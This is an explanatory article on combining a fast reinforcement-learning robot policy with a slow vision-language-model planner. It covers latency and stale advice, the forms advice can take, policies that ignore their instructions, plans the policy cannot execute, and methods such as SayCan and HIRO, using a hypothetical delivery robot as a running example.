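# Combining a fast reinforcement-learning policy with a slow vision-language-model planner: coordination problems and failure modes

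## Two decision-makers at different speeds in one loop

Many robots and game-playing agents now divide control between two learned models. The fast policy is a small model that turns each new camera image or sensor reading into an action many times a second. The slow planner is a large vision-language model (VLM) that takes in images and text, reasons about the scene and the goal, and produces its output after anything from a fraction of a second to many seconds. Engineers pair the two to get both quick reactions and broad knowledge. However, the models work from observations taken at different moments, and their outputs have to be combined. Poor coordination can lead to an unreasonable decision, meaning an action that the two models' combined information should have ruled out.

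A hypothetical delivery robot travels along city sidewalks at 1.4 m/s. Its policy runs at 10 Hz, so the robot moves 14 cm in each control tick (one step of the fast loop, lasting 0.1 seconds). Its planner takes 2 seconds to answer, which is 20 ticks, or 2.8 m of sidewalk. Suppose a camera image shows wet concrete 2.5 m ahead, and only the planner can recognise it. If the robot doesn't slow down, its wheels reach the concrete before the planner's warning reaches the policy.

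### A policy trained by reward

A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the situation is called the state. For the delivery robot, the state is its position, its speed and the location of everything around it. The robot has only an observation, a partial and noisy view of the state, since no camera sees behind a parked van. An action is a steering and speed command. After each action the environment returns a reward, a single number whose formula the designers choose, perhaps a small bonus for every metre of progress and a large penalty for a collision. With no labels for the right action, the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and the learning algorithm makes the ones that led to more reward more likely.

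What counts is reward over time. The quantity that training maximises is the expected discounted return,

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, offers a rule of thumb: γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of about T steps, so with steps of 0.1 seconds a discount factor of 0.95 means roughly 2 seconds. For the delivery robot that is the length of one planner call. A collision 2 seconds ahead then weighs 36% as much as an immediate one, and a penalty 10 seconds ahead weighs about 0.6%. Such a policy will steer round a bollard, but it has almost no incentive to change sides of the street because scaffolding closes the sidewalk 14 m further on.

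Designers can extend the horizon to 10 seconds by raising γ to 0.99, but this makes learning harder because the algorithm must work out which of many earlier actions earned a late reward. In *DSADF*, Dou, Cui and colleagues (2025) name this credit assignment problem as one reason RL agents do poorly on long tasks. Their system pairs an RL agent with a VLM in two simulated environments, Crafter and Housekeep.

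Most planners need a policy that accepts instructions. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), chooses action a based on the state s and a goal g, and its reward depends on reaching that goal. The same network can drive to the next corner or pull up at a doorway, depending on g. In a two-model system, the planner can supply g as a subgoal, a short task or target that the policy should be able to achieve on its own.

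### What the large model adds, and why neither is enough

A VLM has knowledge that a policy would not learn from any reward function for sidewalk driving. It learns from huge collections of images and text, so it can read a handwritten "use other door" sign or work out what "leave it with the neighbour" requires. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended or trained to output robot actions.

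The policy's weakness is generalisation. RL agents depend on experience specific to their training environment, as Dou and colleagues put it, and even minor changes to that environment can disrupt what they have learned. Goals absent from training are especially difficult, and goals with several steps multiply the combinations the policy would have needed to practise. Varying the training environment partly addresses this. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a company announcement of a humanoid robot's control system, describes a balance controller that learned in more than 200,000 parallel simulations with randomised conditions and then transferred directly to real robots. But randomisation depends on the designers anticipating what to vary. Friction and payload are easy to vary in a simulator, but the meaning of a strip of yellow tape across a sidewalk is not, and unfamiliar environments often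 differ from the training environment in this way.

The large model's most obvious weakness is speed. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists speeds of about 3 Hz for RT-2, an early VLA with 55 billion parameters, 5 Hz for the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA and around 10 Hz for the 3-billion-parameter π0. All three ran on powerful processors that a small robot may not carry. Ten decisions a second would suit the delivery robot, but the rate falls as the model grows, and it falls much further if the model writes out its reasoning word by word before it answers.

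A general-purpose VLM is slow, and it also has not been trained on the robot or game it must control. *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (Wei, Wan et al., 2026) reports that navigation systems that map images and instructions directly to short discrete moves often produce fragmented motion and struggle with moving obstacles. *MotorMind* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026), a summary on a French robotics news site, describes a system in which a general VLM directs a robot arm without task-specific training. The VLM proposes only intermediate-level actions, and a conventional controller carries them out. The robot still needs a specialized controller, though it need not be a learned one.

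Figure's *Helix*, the announcement of an earlier version of the same humanoid system, describes VLM backbones as "general, but not fast" and robot policies as "fast but not general".

Current two-model systems run at widely different rates. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, say that reactive manipulation requires 20 to 50 Hz, and they test their own system with a VLM that refreshes once every 1 or 2 seconds. They report that the original Helix runs its VLM at 7 to 9 Hz and its policy at 200 Hz. The two rates are closer in *NebulaVLA* (2026), where the planner runs at about 10 Hz and the policy at about 20 Hz. The delivery robot's 2-second planner is therefore at the slow end of what researchers now test on robots, although a planner that reasons at length in text can take longer.

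All these designs assume, and Yang and colleagues state explicitly, that the meaning of a scene (which objects are there, roughly where they are, and what the task needs) changes about once a second and often stays the same for several seconds. On this assumption, a control loop that consults the large model at every step wastes most of the computation. The assumption is plausible for a robot arm at a table. On a sidewalk, it holds for the scaffolding and the kerb, but not for a child who has just let go of a parent's hand.

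### The loop and its three arrangements

In pseudocode, the delivery robot's control program looks like this:

```
before setting off:
    advice      <- planner(first observation, instruction)
    advice_time <- time of that observation
    call        <- none

at every control tick (each 0.1 s):
    obs <- read cameras and sensors
    if call has finished:
        advice      <- result of call
        advice_time <- time of the observation sent with call
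        call        <- none
    age    <- current time - advice_time
    action <- policy(obs, advice, age)
    send action to the motors
    if call is none and should_call(obs, advice, age):
        call <- start planner(obs, instruction) in the background
```

The variable `age` measures the staleness of the advice, meaning how old the observation behind it is when the policy uses the advice. Age is counted from when the camera takes the picture, so advice from a planner that takes 2 seconds is already 2 seconds old when it arrives. Not every system passes `age` to the policy, but those in *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026) and by Yang and colleagues do. The pseudocode shows the policy outputting a single action, but many policies output a short sequence of actions at a time, called a chunk.

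The last two lines of the program determine how the two models share time. If the program waits for the planner at that point, the fast loop stops until the answer arrives. In many simulated environments this does no harm, because the simulation advances only when it receives an action. In Crafter, for example, a VLM could spend a minute on one decision and the zombies would not move. Scores from such environments can show whether a planner's advice is good, but not whether it would have arrived in time.

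Latency is the time from receiving an observation to delivering an output. When a large model and an action model run one after the other, their latencies add up (Dey et al.). For the delivery robot, this could mean 2.1 seconds between observation and action, during which it would travel 2.9 m while traffic keeps moving. The robot can halt while it waits, but halting halfway across a driveway has its own risks.

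The alternative is to let the policy keep acting while the planner runs continuously, with each call starting as soon as the last one ends. This corresponds to a `should_call` that always returns true. Dey and colleagues build it as two independent processes. The slow one publishes a fixed-size block of internal features whenever it finishes, and the fast one reads the newest block and its age. The control loop in Yang and colleagues' system also never waits for the VLM. With this design, the delivery robot would make 30 planner calls a minute. The planner's advice would be 2 seconds old when it arrived and nearly 4 seconds old just before the next answer replaced it.

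A designer can also call the planner only on demand, when a trigger (a rule or a learned model) indicates that the policy needs help. Le Fil Robotique's *VerNav* (2026) describes a navigation system in which a fast verifier scores candidate actions and a slower text-generating model runs only when an uncertainty measure triggers it. Much of the appeal is making fewer calls. On a quiet block, the delivery robot might need one call where continuous planning would make 30. However, each answer still arrives 20 ticks after the trigger fires, so the designer must still choose whether the robot halts or continues on old advice while it waits.

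The word "asynchronous" can be ambiguous in this literature. In their survey, Guan and colleagues describe most dual designs as serial because the fast model depends on earlier output from the slow one, but elsewhere they call such designs asynchronous because the fast model reuses that output for several steps. In *LaST0* (2026), the slow component runs at every second, fourth or eighth step, and the fast component runs at every step. A fixed ratio like this sets how often the slow component runs, but does not by itself determine whether the robot stands idle while that component is running.

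### System 1 and System 2

Engineers commonly call the fast policy "System 1" and the slow planner "System 2". The terms come from psychology, and Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* did the most to popularize them. *Of 2 Minds*, a reprint of the book's first chapter, credits the labels to the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. In Kahneman's account, System 1 works automatically and quickly, with little or no effort. System 2 directs attention to effortful mental work, such as multiplying 17 by 24. It usually does little and accepts System 1's suggestions, but takes over when System 1 runs into difficulty or something surprising happens.

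The on-demand arrangement fits fairly well with what psychologists call the default-interventionist model, in which a process that needs little computation runs all the time and a more demanding one steps in when the first falters. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* contrasts this with a parallel-competitive model, in which both processes run at once and compete for control of behaviour. That is closer to a robot whose planner never stops. *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices* notes that if the two systems simply raced, the faster would win almost every time and the slower would be irrelevant. A robot that runs its policy and planner at once therefore needs a rule that gives weight to the planner's later answer.

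In other respects the analogy is loose. Kahneman's System 1 proposes and his System 2 endorses or corrects, whereas in most robots the planner sets a subgoal and the policy carries it out. His System 1 also does far more than a small control policy can. It reads words on billboards, understands simple sentences and detects hostility in a voice, all of which a robot has to leave to the VLM. It also maintains the model of normality that makes surprise possible, such as surprise at a barking cat. A policy trained to drive along sidewalks may have no comparable model, so it may not detect that a scene is strange.

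People also have a single limited supply of attention, which is why Kahneman advises against attempting 17 × 24 during a left turn into dense traffic. In a robot with a separate processor for each model, the planner and policy don't compete in this way. Practice also makes people's effortful skills automatic, but a robot's planner doesn't pass skills to its policy unless an engineer arranges further training.

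Slowness also doesn't reliably come with the other traits on the psychologists' lists. *Dual Process Theory* points out that even six paired features allow 64 combinations, and that they are unlikely to always occur together. NebulaVLA's "System 2" runs at 10 Hz, as fast as the delivery robot's policy, and Figure has added a "System 0" beneath the other two. Kahneman regarded his two systems as useful fictions for describing one mind, whereas the robot actually contains two models.

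### Policies that learned from demonstrations

Many dual-system robots use a fast policy trained without rewards. Dey and colleagues trained theirs to imitate recorded demonstrations (2,000 for one set of simulated manipulation tasks), and Yang and colleagues also trained their fast component on recorded episodes. Figure's System 0, which runs at 1,000 Hz, is a partial exception. It learned from human motion data and from RL in simulation, but it is used to balance the body and track the joint targets that System 1 sends.

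An imitation-trained policy copies a demonstrator, and it tends to fail when its own small errors lead to situations missing from the recordings. A policy trained by reward has been trained on many of its own mistakes and often comes with an estimate of future return, but it optimizes for whatever the reward function measures, and it learns to follow the planner's advice only if doing so raised the return during training. It is also harder to train an RL policy to handle old advice. Dey and colleagues can pair a current image with features from an earlier frame of the same recording, whereas an RL policy creates new situations as it learns, so its training loop must include a planner or a substitute that takes less compute. The training method doesn't change how far a robot travels during a 2-second planner call, but tolerance for stale advice measured in an imitation-trained policy needs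 to be tested again before anyone relies on it for an RL policy.

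## What the planner passes to the policy

In the delivery robot's control program, the planner passes everything to the policy through one variable, `advice`, whose form is the interface between the two models. It can be a sentence, a point in the camera image or a block of numbers from inside the VLM, and this choice limits which instructions the planner can convey. Even an interface that can carry detailed instructions is useless if the policy has learned to act without using it.

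### The main forms

Suppose the planner has recognised wet concrete on the right half of the sidewalk. The table compares four ways of passing this on.

| Interface | What the planner might send | What it can express | Can a person read it? | Must the models train together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "Keep left until the traffic cone" | Any command in the policy's vocabulary, but positions only loosely | Yes | No, if the policy has learned the vocabulary |
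| Waypoint or path in the image | A pixel on the dry half of the sidewalk | Where to go, but not why or how carefully | Yes, drawn over the image | No |
| Internal features | A block of numbers from the VLM's layers | Potentially anything the VLM has extracted from the scene | No | The policy must train on that VLM's features, but the VLM can stay frozen |
| Shared weights | Features that the VLM's own last layers turn into actions | As for internal features | No | Yes |

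A planner that passes instructions to the policy in words is easy to detach. In the manipulation system *DSWAM* (2026), the planner receives five recent camera frames every 2 seconds and returns the next subtask as a short command. If engineers switch the planner off, the policy receives the user's original instruction instead.

Other planners specify positions. The planner in *VP-VLA* (2026) marks the policy's targets on the camera image. In *HITCH* (2026), a VLM operates a humanoid robot by setting its posture, its palm positions and a point to walk to. A planner can also choose among trajectories that the policy proposes.

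Passing internal features gives the policy more detail but makes the planner's output harder for people to read. In *LeVERB* (2025), a vision-language model passes a single vector to a humanoid's action policy, which sends nothing back. The two models are trained separately, so the action policy can learn to move without the heavy computation of rendering images.

DualVLN, Wei and colleagues' navigation system, combines a human-readable point with features that people can't interpret. Its 7-billion-parameter planner runs at 2 Hz and outputs the pixel coordinates of the farthest visible point on the route. If the view is poor, it first turns or tilts the camera by 15 degrees. After training the planner, the researchers froze it and appended four learnable query vectors to its input. The queries extract features for a small policy that runs at 30 Hz and outputs 32 closely spaced waypoints.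 The policy learned from recorded trajectories.

Performance fell when Wei and colleagues removed the pixel goal or replaced the learned queries with the VLM's ordinary features for that pixel. Training both models in one stage, without pixel goals, slowed the policy's learning and weakened the planner's generalisation. *VLNVerse* (2025) describes a similar system that first trains the two models separately with pixel goals, then fine-tunes them jointly and replaces the pixel with learned tokens. The stated reason for replacing the pixel is geometric ambiguity, because a pixel gives a direction but not a distance.

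### When the interface is too coarse

If the delivery robot's policy accepts only "next corner", "stop" and "wait", the planner cannot direct the robot around the concrete. Even if the planner recognises the hazard and works out a detour, it can send nothing better than "stop".

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recorded this kind of failure on a real robot arm in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*. The planner was Gemini 3.0, an off-the-shelf VLM, and the policy had learned by imitation from a dataset with no mention of screws. The task was to put a screw on a plate. When the planner sent "grasp the screw", the arm picked up a piece of corn. The planner detected the mistake in the next image, sent "release the corn" and then repeated "grasp the screw". In four attempts the arm picked up the corn twice and a mushroom twice. The planner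 had correctly identified the target and the error, but it could send only subtasks in words, and the policy didn't recognise the object named.

The remedy was to train the policy on many styles of command. An automatic pipeline relabelled the existing recordings with subtasks ("reach for the carrot"), simple motions ("move left"), paths for the gripper, points in the image and combinations of these. This turned 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands. The planner could then choose a style, watch the result and try another if the arm went wrong. For the screw, it could send pixel coordinates instead of the name.

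On ten multi-step tasks, a standard policy without a planner made 48% of the possible progress. Adding a planner restricted to subtasks raised this to 64%, and a planner that could choose among styles raised it to 84%. That planner still reached 78% without explicit reasoning, so most of its improvement over subtasks came from the interface. On the screw task, the planner restricted to subtasks scored 30%, while the standard policy alone scored 60%. Scores on a single task are noisy, but a planner that keeps repeating a command the policy misunderstands could plausibly do worse than no planner.

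In a separate test, a person took the planner's place and could change the command at most once every 2 seconds. When the person could use every command style, the success rate was close to 100%, so the policy could already make the necessary movements. Point commands worked best for unfamiliar objects, while simple motion commands worked best for spatial relations. The remaining failures with the VLM came mostly from its limited ability to predict which commands the policy would follow.

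A coarse interface limits the policy however it was trained, but the remedy depends on the training method. For a policy trained on recordings, relabelling them with new styles of command takes little work. An RL policy would need a reward for each style, which is simple to write for "reach this point" and harder for "move left towards the carrot".

### When the policy ignores its instruction

A policy can also disregard an instruction even when the instruction is specific. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, by keeping the familiar scenes but giving new instructions that the robot could carry out. π0.5, one of the strongest imitation-trained policies, succeeds on 96.9% of the original tasks. Given the new instructions, it completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old task in 60.9%.

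In one group of scenes, removing the object from the old task raised average success across three policies from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had therefore been leading the policies to ignore their instructions, but this can't explain all the failures, since most trials still failed without the object.

Training data explain much of this behaviour. If a scene with a cabinet nearly always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the image is enough to predict the right action. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested this by training a policy without instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a policy that received them. But in the part of LIBERO where the same arrangement of objects serves several tasks, success was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. Imitation can teach a policy to follow instructions,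 provided that nothing else in the training scenes reveals the task.

The argument has a short mathematical form. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The conditional entropy H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known. The information that the instruction adds about the action cannot exceed it:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

*APT* (2026) shows that if H(ℓ | v), the entropy of the instruction given the image, is at most ε, the best policy that sees only images has a training loss at most ε above that of the best policy that also reads the instruction. The image-only solution is simpler, so training tends towards it.

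Some policies respond to the instruction only by retrieving a familiar trajectory, which *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes from dependence on the scene. *HITCH* gives the example of a robot that puts an object where it belonged in the training layouts without looking at the new layout. A test that checks only whether changing the instruction changes the action would miss this problem.

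Fang and colleagues offer a partial repair that leaves the trained policy unchanged. At each step they compute one action with the instruction and one without it, and then amplify the difference:

a = a_without + ω·(a_with − a_without), with ω above 1.

Using a separately trained image-only model to supply a_without raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. π0.5 also completed the old task less often, in 36.2% of trials, leaving many trials with neither task done. Lian and colleagues instead changed the training objective to favour actions that carry information about the instruction beyond what the image gives. Success in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes differ from those used in training, rose from 55.2% to 66.5%.

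### A waypoint with no effect

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a policy follows a precise target position more closely than a sentence, using a system adapted from π0.5. A VLM planner writes a list of waypoints, each with a target arm position, a gripper state and a duration. A policy trained by imitation turns each waypoint into continuous motion, and it also receives the images and the instruction.

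The original planner took about 1.1 seconds to write each plan on a real robot, but its target positions made almost no difference to what the arm did. To measure their effect, the researchers held fixed the images, the instruction, the robot state and the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. They then replaced the waypoint's target position with the arm's current position, which in effect made the plan to stay put. This changed the actions 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did, while swapping the main camera image changed them 2.8 times as much as new noise. When the researchers erased every target position during 500 full episodes, the success rate stayed at 91.0%.

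Feeding the target waypoint into every layer of the policy reduced its success rate to 15%. The policy's actions now depended heavily on the waypoint, and their response to camera images fell to 27% of its former level. The displacement from the current position to the waypoint is roughly the sum of the actions the policy must learn to predict, so the policy could fit its training data from the displacement alone, without using the images to correct its course.

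The version that worked kept this direct route but let the target influence only the early, coarse stage of generating an action. During training, the researchers also added noise to the target and hid it 15% of the time, so the policy still had to use the images. Erasing the target now changed the actions by 42.6% of the noise effect, and the policy kept 82% of its response to images. Success rose to 96.2%, and erasing the targets reduced it by 7.4 points. The robot still completed nearly nine in ten episodes without them, because the images and the instruction carried most of the information.

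Xie and colleagues trained each version once, on a single architecture. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 46 to 51 out of 60, a difference too small to be strong evidence of improvement. Their test should also work for an RL policy. One could keep the observation fixed, change the goal, and compare both the actions and the return. The collapse to 15% is less likely to recur in that form, because RL has no recorded actions that the target could reveal.

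### The same shortcut under reward

Learning from reward doesn't remove the temptation to ignore the goal. Consider a junction in the delivery robot's simulator where the goal is "straight on" in 98 of every 100 training episodes and "turn right" in the other 2. The return is 1 if the robot enters the street that the goal names and 0 otherwise. A policy that follows the goal averages 1. A policy that always drives straight on averages

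0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98.

A policy that ignores the goal loses 2% of the return, and using the goal improves the return in only 20 of every 1,000 training episodes. If scaffolding goes up after deployment and half of the planner's calls specify a right turn, the same policy will enter the wrong street half the time.

More generally, let ε be the probability that the goal differs from the usual one for that scene, and let returns lie between R_min and R_max. A policy that recognises the scene and always pursues its usual goal loses nothing when that is the actual goal. Otherwise it loses at most R_max − R_min. Its expected loss is therefore at most

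ε·(R_max − R_min).

This bound means a policy loses little reward by ignoring the planner, but an algorithm that explores enough may still learn to collect the last 2%. Designers can also penalize mistakes more heavily. If entering the wrong street loses 10 points, the policy that always drives straight on averages only 0.78.

A better remedy is to break the link between scene and goal, which is easy in a simulator. If the designers choose the two goals equally often at every junction, a policy that ignores the goal earns half the return. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017) did this with one agent and three equally frequent tasks that it could not tell apart by sight. The robot's starting pose can still reveal the goal, though. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020), the robot arm sometimes started near the drawer when the task was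 to open it, so the researchers reset it to a neutral position before testing. A delivery robot that always starts facing its destination would have the same problem.

RL can also reuse experience under a different goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that an algorithm can relabel a recorded episode with another goal and recompute the rewards, because the commanded goal doesn't affect how the world responds to an action. The most common method, hindsight experience replay, often uses a state the agent reached as the new goal. An episode in which the robot turned right by mistake becomes a successful example of "turn right". *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits much of the method's success to the greater variety of state and goal pairs it creates. But relabelling can't supply behaviour that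 never occurred. If the robot has only driven straight, every state it reached lies straight ahead, and the old correlation remains.

### Shared weights or replaceable parts

Most small policies start without the VLM's general knowledge and receive only what the interface carries. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-in-Slow*, tried to avoid this limitation by building the fast policy out of the VLM itself. The slow system uses all 32 layers of the language model to process the image and instruction, and the last two layers also serve as the fast system. These two layers receive features from an intermediate layer, along with the current image, the robot's state and a 3D point cloud, and generate the actions.

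The two systems train together on demonstrations. One part of the training objective teaches the fast blocks to produce actions, and the other preserves the VLM's ability to predict text or action tokens. Without the second part, the success rate on ten simulated tasks fell from 69% to 62%.

Fast-in-Slow's 69% compares with 61% for CogACT and 55% for π0, two systems that attach a separate action model to a VLM. Fast-in-Slow produced 21.9 decisions a second, against 9.8 for CogACT and 13.8 for π0. The headline figure of 117.7 Hz counts the eight actions in each chunk separately. On two real robots, Fast-in-Slow averaged 68% and 74%, against 59% and 61% for π0. With unfamiliar objects in one of the real tasks, Fast-in-Slow's success rate fell from 80% to 65%, while π0's fell from 65% to 40%.

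These comparisons support the design as a whole, but they don't isolate the benefit of shared weights. Without the point cloud, Fast-in-Slow's success in simulation fell to 61%, level with CogACT. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of shared blocks and the refresh ratio are fixed, so the slow system updates once every four fast steps however quickly the scene is changing. In RL training, every simulated step would have to run through blocks of a 7-billion-parameter model, and every reward-driven update could damage the planner that shares them.

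When the planner and policy are separate models, engineers can replace one and keep the other. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues tested their planning method with two policies trained on the same styles of command, and success was 84.6% with one and 83.7% with the other. But a replacement may work less well. When Wei and colleagues replaced DualVLN's own policy with each of two existing navigation policies, success in unfamiliar buildings fell from 63.6% to 58.7% with one and 47.1% with the other. The replacements needed a point in 3D space, and a small error in the planner's choice of pixel could move that point a long way, even though the researchers supplied exact depth. DualVLN's own policy tolerated small errors in the goal but not large ones.

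An explicit interface, such as words or waypoints, also suits RL because a simulator can generate waypoints or simple commands in place of the planner during training. Engineers can later install a better planner without retraining the policy, whereas a policy that reads the VLM's internal features generally needs retraining when the VLM changes. The new planner may still send subgoals that the policy never practised.

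## Plans the policy cannot carry out

Suppose the planner sends the delivery robot across the road to avoid scaffolding. The route makes sense, and the policy heads for the right spot on the far side. But the kerb there is 12 cm high and the policy has trained only on kerbs up to 5 cm, so the robot stops against it, still in the road.

Executability is the probability that a policy reaches a given subgoal from a given state in the time allowed. It was low for this subgoal, but it can change over a short distance. The same policy might succeed nearly every time if it crossed three metres to the left, where the kerb drops to road level.

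A plan can be executable without being sensible, as when the robot drives to the wrong address. A policy can also fail at a movement it is able to make because it misread or ignored the instruction, as when the robot arm was told to grasp a screw and picked up corn. These failures need different remedies, since a clearer command would help the arm but wouldn't enable the delivery robot to climb the kerb.

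### Right skills, wrong targets

In *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots*, Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot that has to push objects out of its way or into place. It has two fast policies, one for walking to a target position and one for pushing an object to one. Both were trained by RL in simulation under randomised conditions and ran on the real robot without further training, so the results apply directly to RL policies. The planner is less typical because it is a language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that reads a text description of the scene with positions supplied by a motion-capture system. A VLM working from camera images would probably make more mistakes about where things are.

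The planner writes all the remaining steps, each with a skill, an object if needed, and a target position and heading, but the robot carries out only the first. The program calls the planner again once the robot or object is within 15 cm and 15° of its target and the robot is standing still. If the policy never gets the robot or object that close, the program doesn't call the planner again and the trial fails.

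Over nine scenarios with five trials each, the planner chose the right skills in the right order in 44 of 45 trials, but the robot completed the task in only 34. The 11 failures had several causes:

| Failed trials | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | The planner sent the robot through a gap slightly narrower than its body |
| 1 | The planner chose a spot for the pushed object that blocked the way to the goal |
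| 1 | The pushing policy did not get the object close enough to its target |
| 2 | The pushing policy drove the robot out of the room |
| 2 | The planner's walking target left the robot at a distance from the object that the pushing policy had not met in training |
| 4 | The planner's choice of heading left the object on the robot's right, but the policy had learned to push mainly with its left side |

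The first two plans would have failed with any policy. In the last six trials, the robot could walk to the place the planner chose, and pushing was the right thing to do next, but the policy couldn't push reliably from there. The probability of completing both steps is

P(walk succeeds) × P(push succeeds | where the walk ended),

and the planner had chosen an end point that made the second factor small. These six failures all occurred in the two scenarios that required the robot to push, walk and push again, a sequence missing from the planner's training data. The robot completed 4 of those 10 trials, compared with 30 of the other 35.

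The pushing policy succeeded in 93.3% of 1,000 simulated tests, but those tests drew their starting states from the same range as training, where the robot always began close to the object. On the real robot, the planner's previous step determined the starting state. A high average success rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy can carry out a particular plan.

The planner could not have learned this from its training data, which came from a simple 2D simulation where every skill put the robot or object exactly at the specified target, apart from some added noise. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem of choosing targets either. In a separate geometric test of the push-walk-push task, GPT-5.5 chose the right skills in all 30 scenes once its prompt described the pattern, but eight of its plans failed because of bad target positions.

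Jetti and colleagues note that engineers could retrain the pushing policy on the states the planner creates. They favour linking the planner's choice of targets more closely to what the policies can do.

### Weighting a plan by its chance of success

RL can supply an estimate of executability. Many RL algorithms train a value function, V(s, g), which estimates the return the policy will collect from state s while pursuing subgoal g. If the reward is 1 for success at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, then

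V(s, g) = 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success).

With other rewards, the value is harder to interpret. Under a discount factor of 0.99, a subgoal that the policy is certain to reach after 100 ticks has a value of only 0.37, so a distant but safe target can have the same value as a risky one nearby. The reward for the quadruped's pushing policy has ten terms, including penalties for joint torque and abrupt movements, so its value function doesn't give a probability of success. To estimate that probability, engineers would have to train a separate estimator with a success-or-failure reward.

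Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, introduced a system called SayCan that combines such estimates with a language model's preferences. The language model assigns each available skill a probability of being a useful next step for the user's instruction. SayCan multiplies this by the skill's value in the current state and runs the skill with the highest product:

score(g) = p(g | instruction) × V(s, g).

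SayCan, the method in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, scores each skill by multiplying the language model's probability that the skill is useful by the value function's estimate of the probability that it will succeed. If a failed skill contributes nothing, this product is proportional to the probability of making progress. In an example on the project page, the language model scores "pick up the sponge" highest, but the value function gives it a low score because the robot can't do it yet, so SayCan selects "find a sponge".

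Ahn and colleagues tested the system with 101 instructions on a mobile robot in a mock kitchen. The system planned correctly for 84% of the instructions and completed 74%. Without the value functions, correct plans fell to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for instructions that depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it.

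Part of this gain may not carry over to a VLM planner. SayCan's language model received no images, so the value functions were also its only source of information about the scene. A VLM can detect from an image that no sponge is in view, but it would still need an estimate of whether the policy can pick one up. SayCan also used RL-trained value functions even for skills trained by imitation, so the estimates did not always describe the policy that was acting.

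The delivery robot can use the same calculation when scaffolding blocks the sidewalk. The planner prefers the short passage underneath, but loose boards cover its floor and the policy has trained only on smooth paving. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Subgoal | Planner's preference | True executability | Product | Value estimate | Product using the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
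| Take the passage under the scaffolding | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Use the crossing and the opposite sidewalk | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With the true probabilities, the robot uses the crossing. But the value function is a neural network that outputs a number for any input, and it has never processed an image of loose boards. If it treats the boards as ordinary paving and outputs 0.80, the robot chooses the passage, although its real chance of making progress there is less than half that at the crossing. Any estimate above 0.45 would have the same effect.

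Choosing the candidate with the highest product makes such errors more likely to matter, because when there are many candidates, some will have values that are too high by chance, and the selection favours them. A planner with broad knowledge makes this worse because it can propose subgoals far from anything in the policy's training.

The method also depends on the planner rating some subgoals clearly higher than others. If the planner gave the three subgoals 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, waiting would be chosen with a score of 0.30, because doing nothing always succeeds.

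In SayCan's tests, 35% of the errors came from the value functions and the rest from the language model. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't easily respond when a skill fails despite a high value. After running a skill, the program adds the skill's name to the language model's prompt even if the skill failed, so the model chooses the next step as if the skill had succeeded.

### When the planner's experience goes out of date

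Engineers can let the planner learn from the results of its own subgoals instead of relying on a separate estimate. But if the policy is learning at the same time, those results soon go out of date, a problem called non-stationarity.

Suppose that early in training the planner sends "cross the driveway" 50 times and the policy succeeds 5 times. The policy later improves and would succeed in 9 attempts out of 10, but the success rate in the planner's stored data is still 10%, so the planner rarely chooses the driveway and collects little new evidence. Even after 50 more attempts with 45 successes, the combined success rate would be only 50%. A running tally of how often each subgoal succeeds has the same weakness.

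According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, when results change, the planner can't easily distinguish the effect of its own choice of subgoal from the effect of a change in the policy.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum et al., 2018) introduced HIRO, now a classic remedy. HIRO keeps the old experience but changes the recorded subgoals to match how the current policy behaves. Suppose the planner once asked for a point 3 m ahead, but the untrained policy drifted 1 m to the left. The current policy would make those movements only if told to go 1 m left, so HIRO replaces the recorded subgoal with "1 m left".

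To find the replacement, the algorithm looks for the subgoal g that minimises

Σ ‖a_i − π(s_i, g)‖²,

the squared difference between the recorded actions a_i and those the current policy π would take in the same states. HIRO compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random variations around that change.

Nachum and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. Training without the correction worked quite well on the easier tasks, but the correction clearly helped on the two hardest, in which the robot had to move a block to open or bridge its route. They also tried training the policy first and then freezing it, which removes the non-stationarity. This gave the best results on the simplest task but did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the policy needed to keep learning new movements as the robot reached new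 areas.

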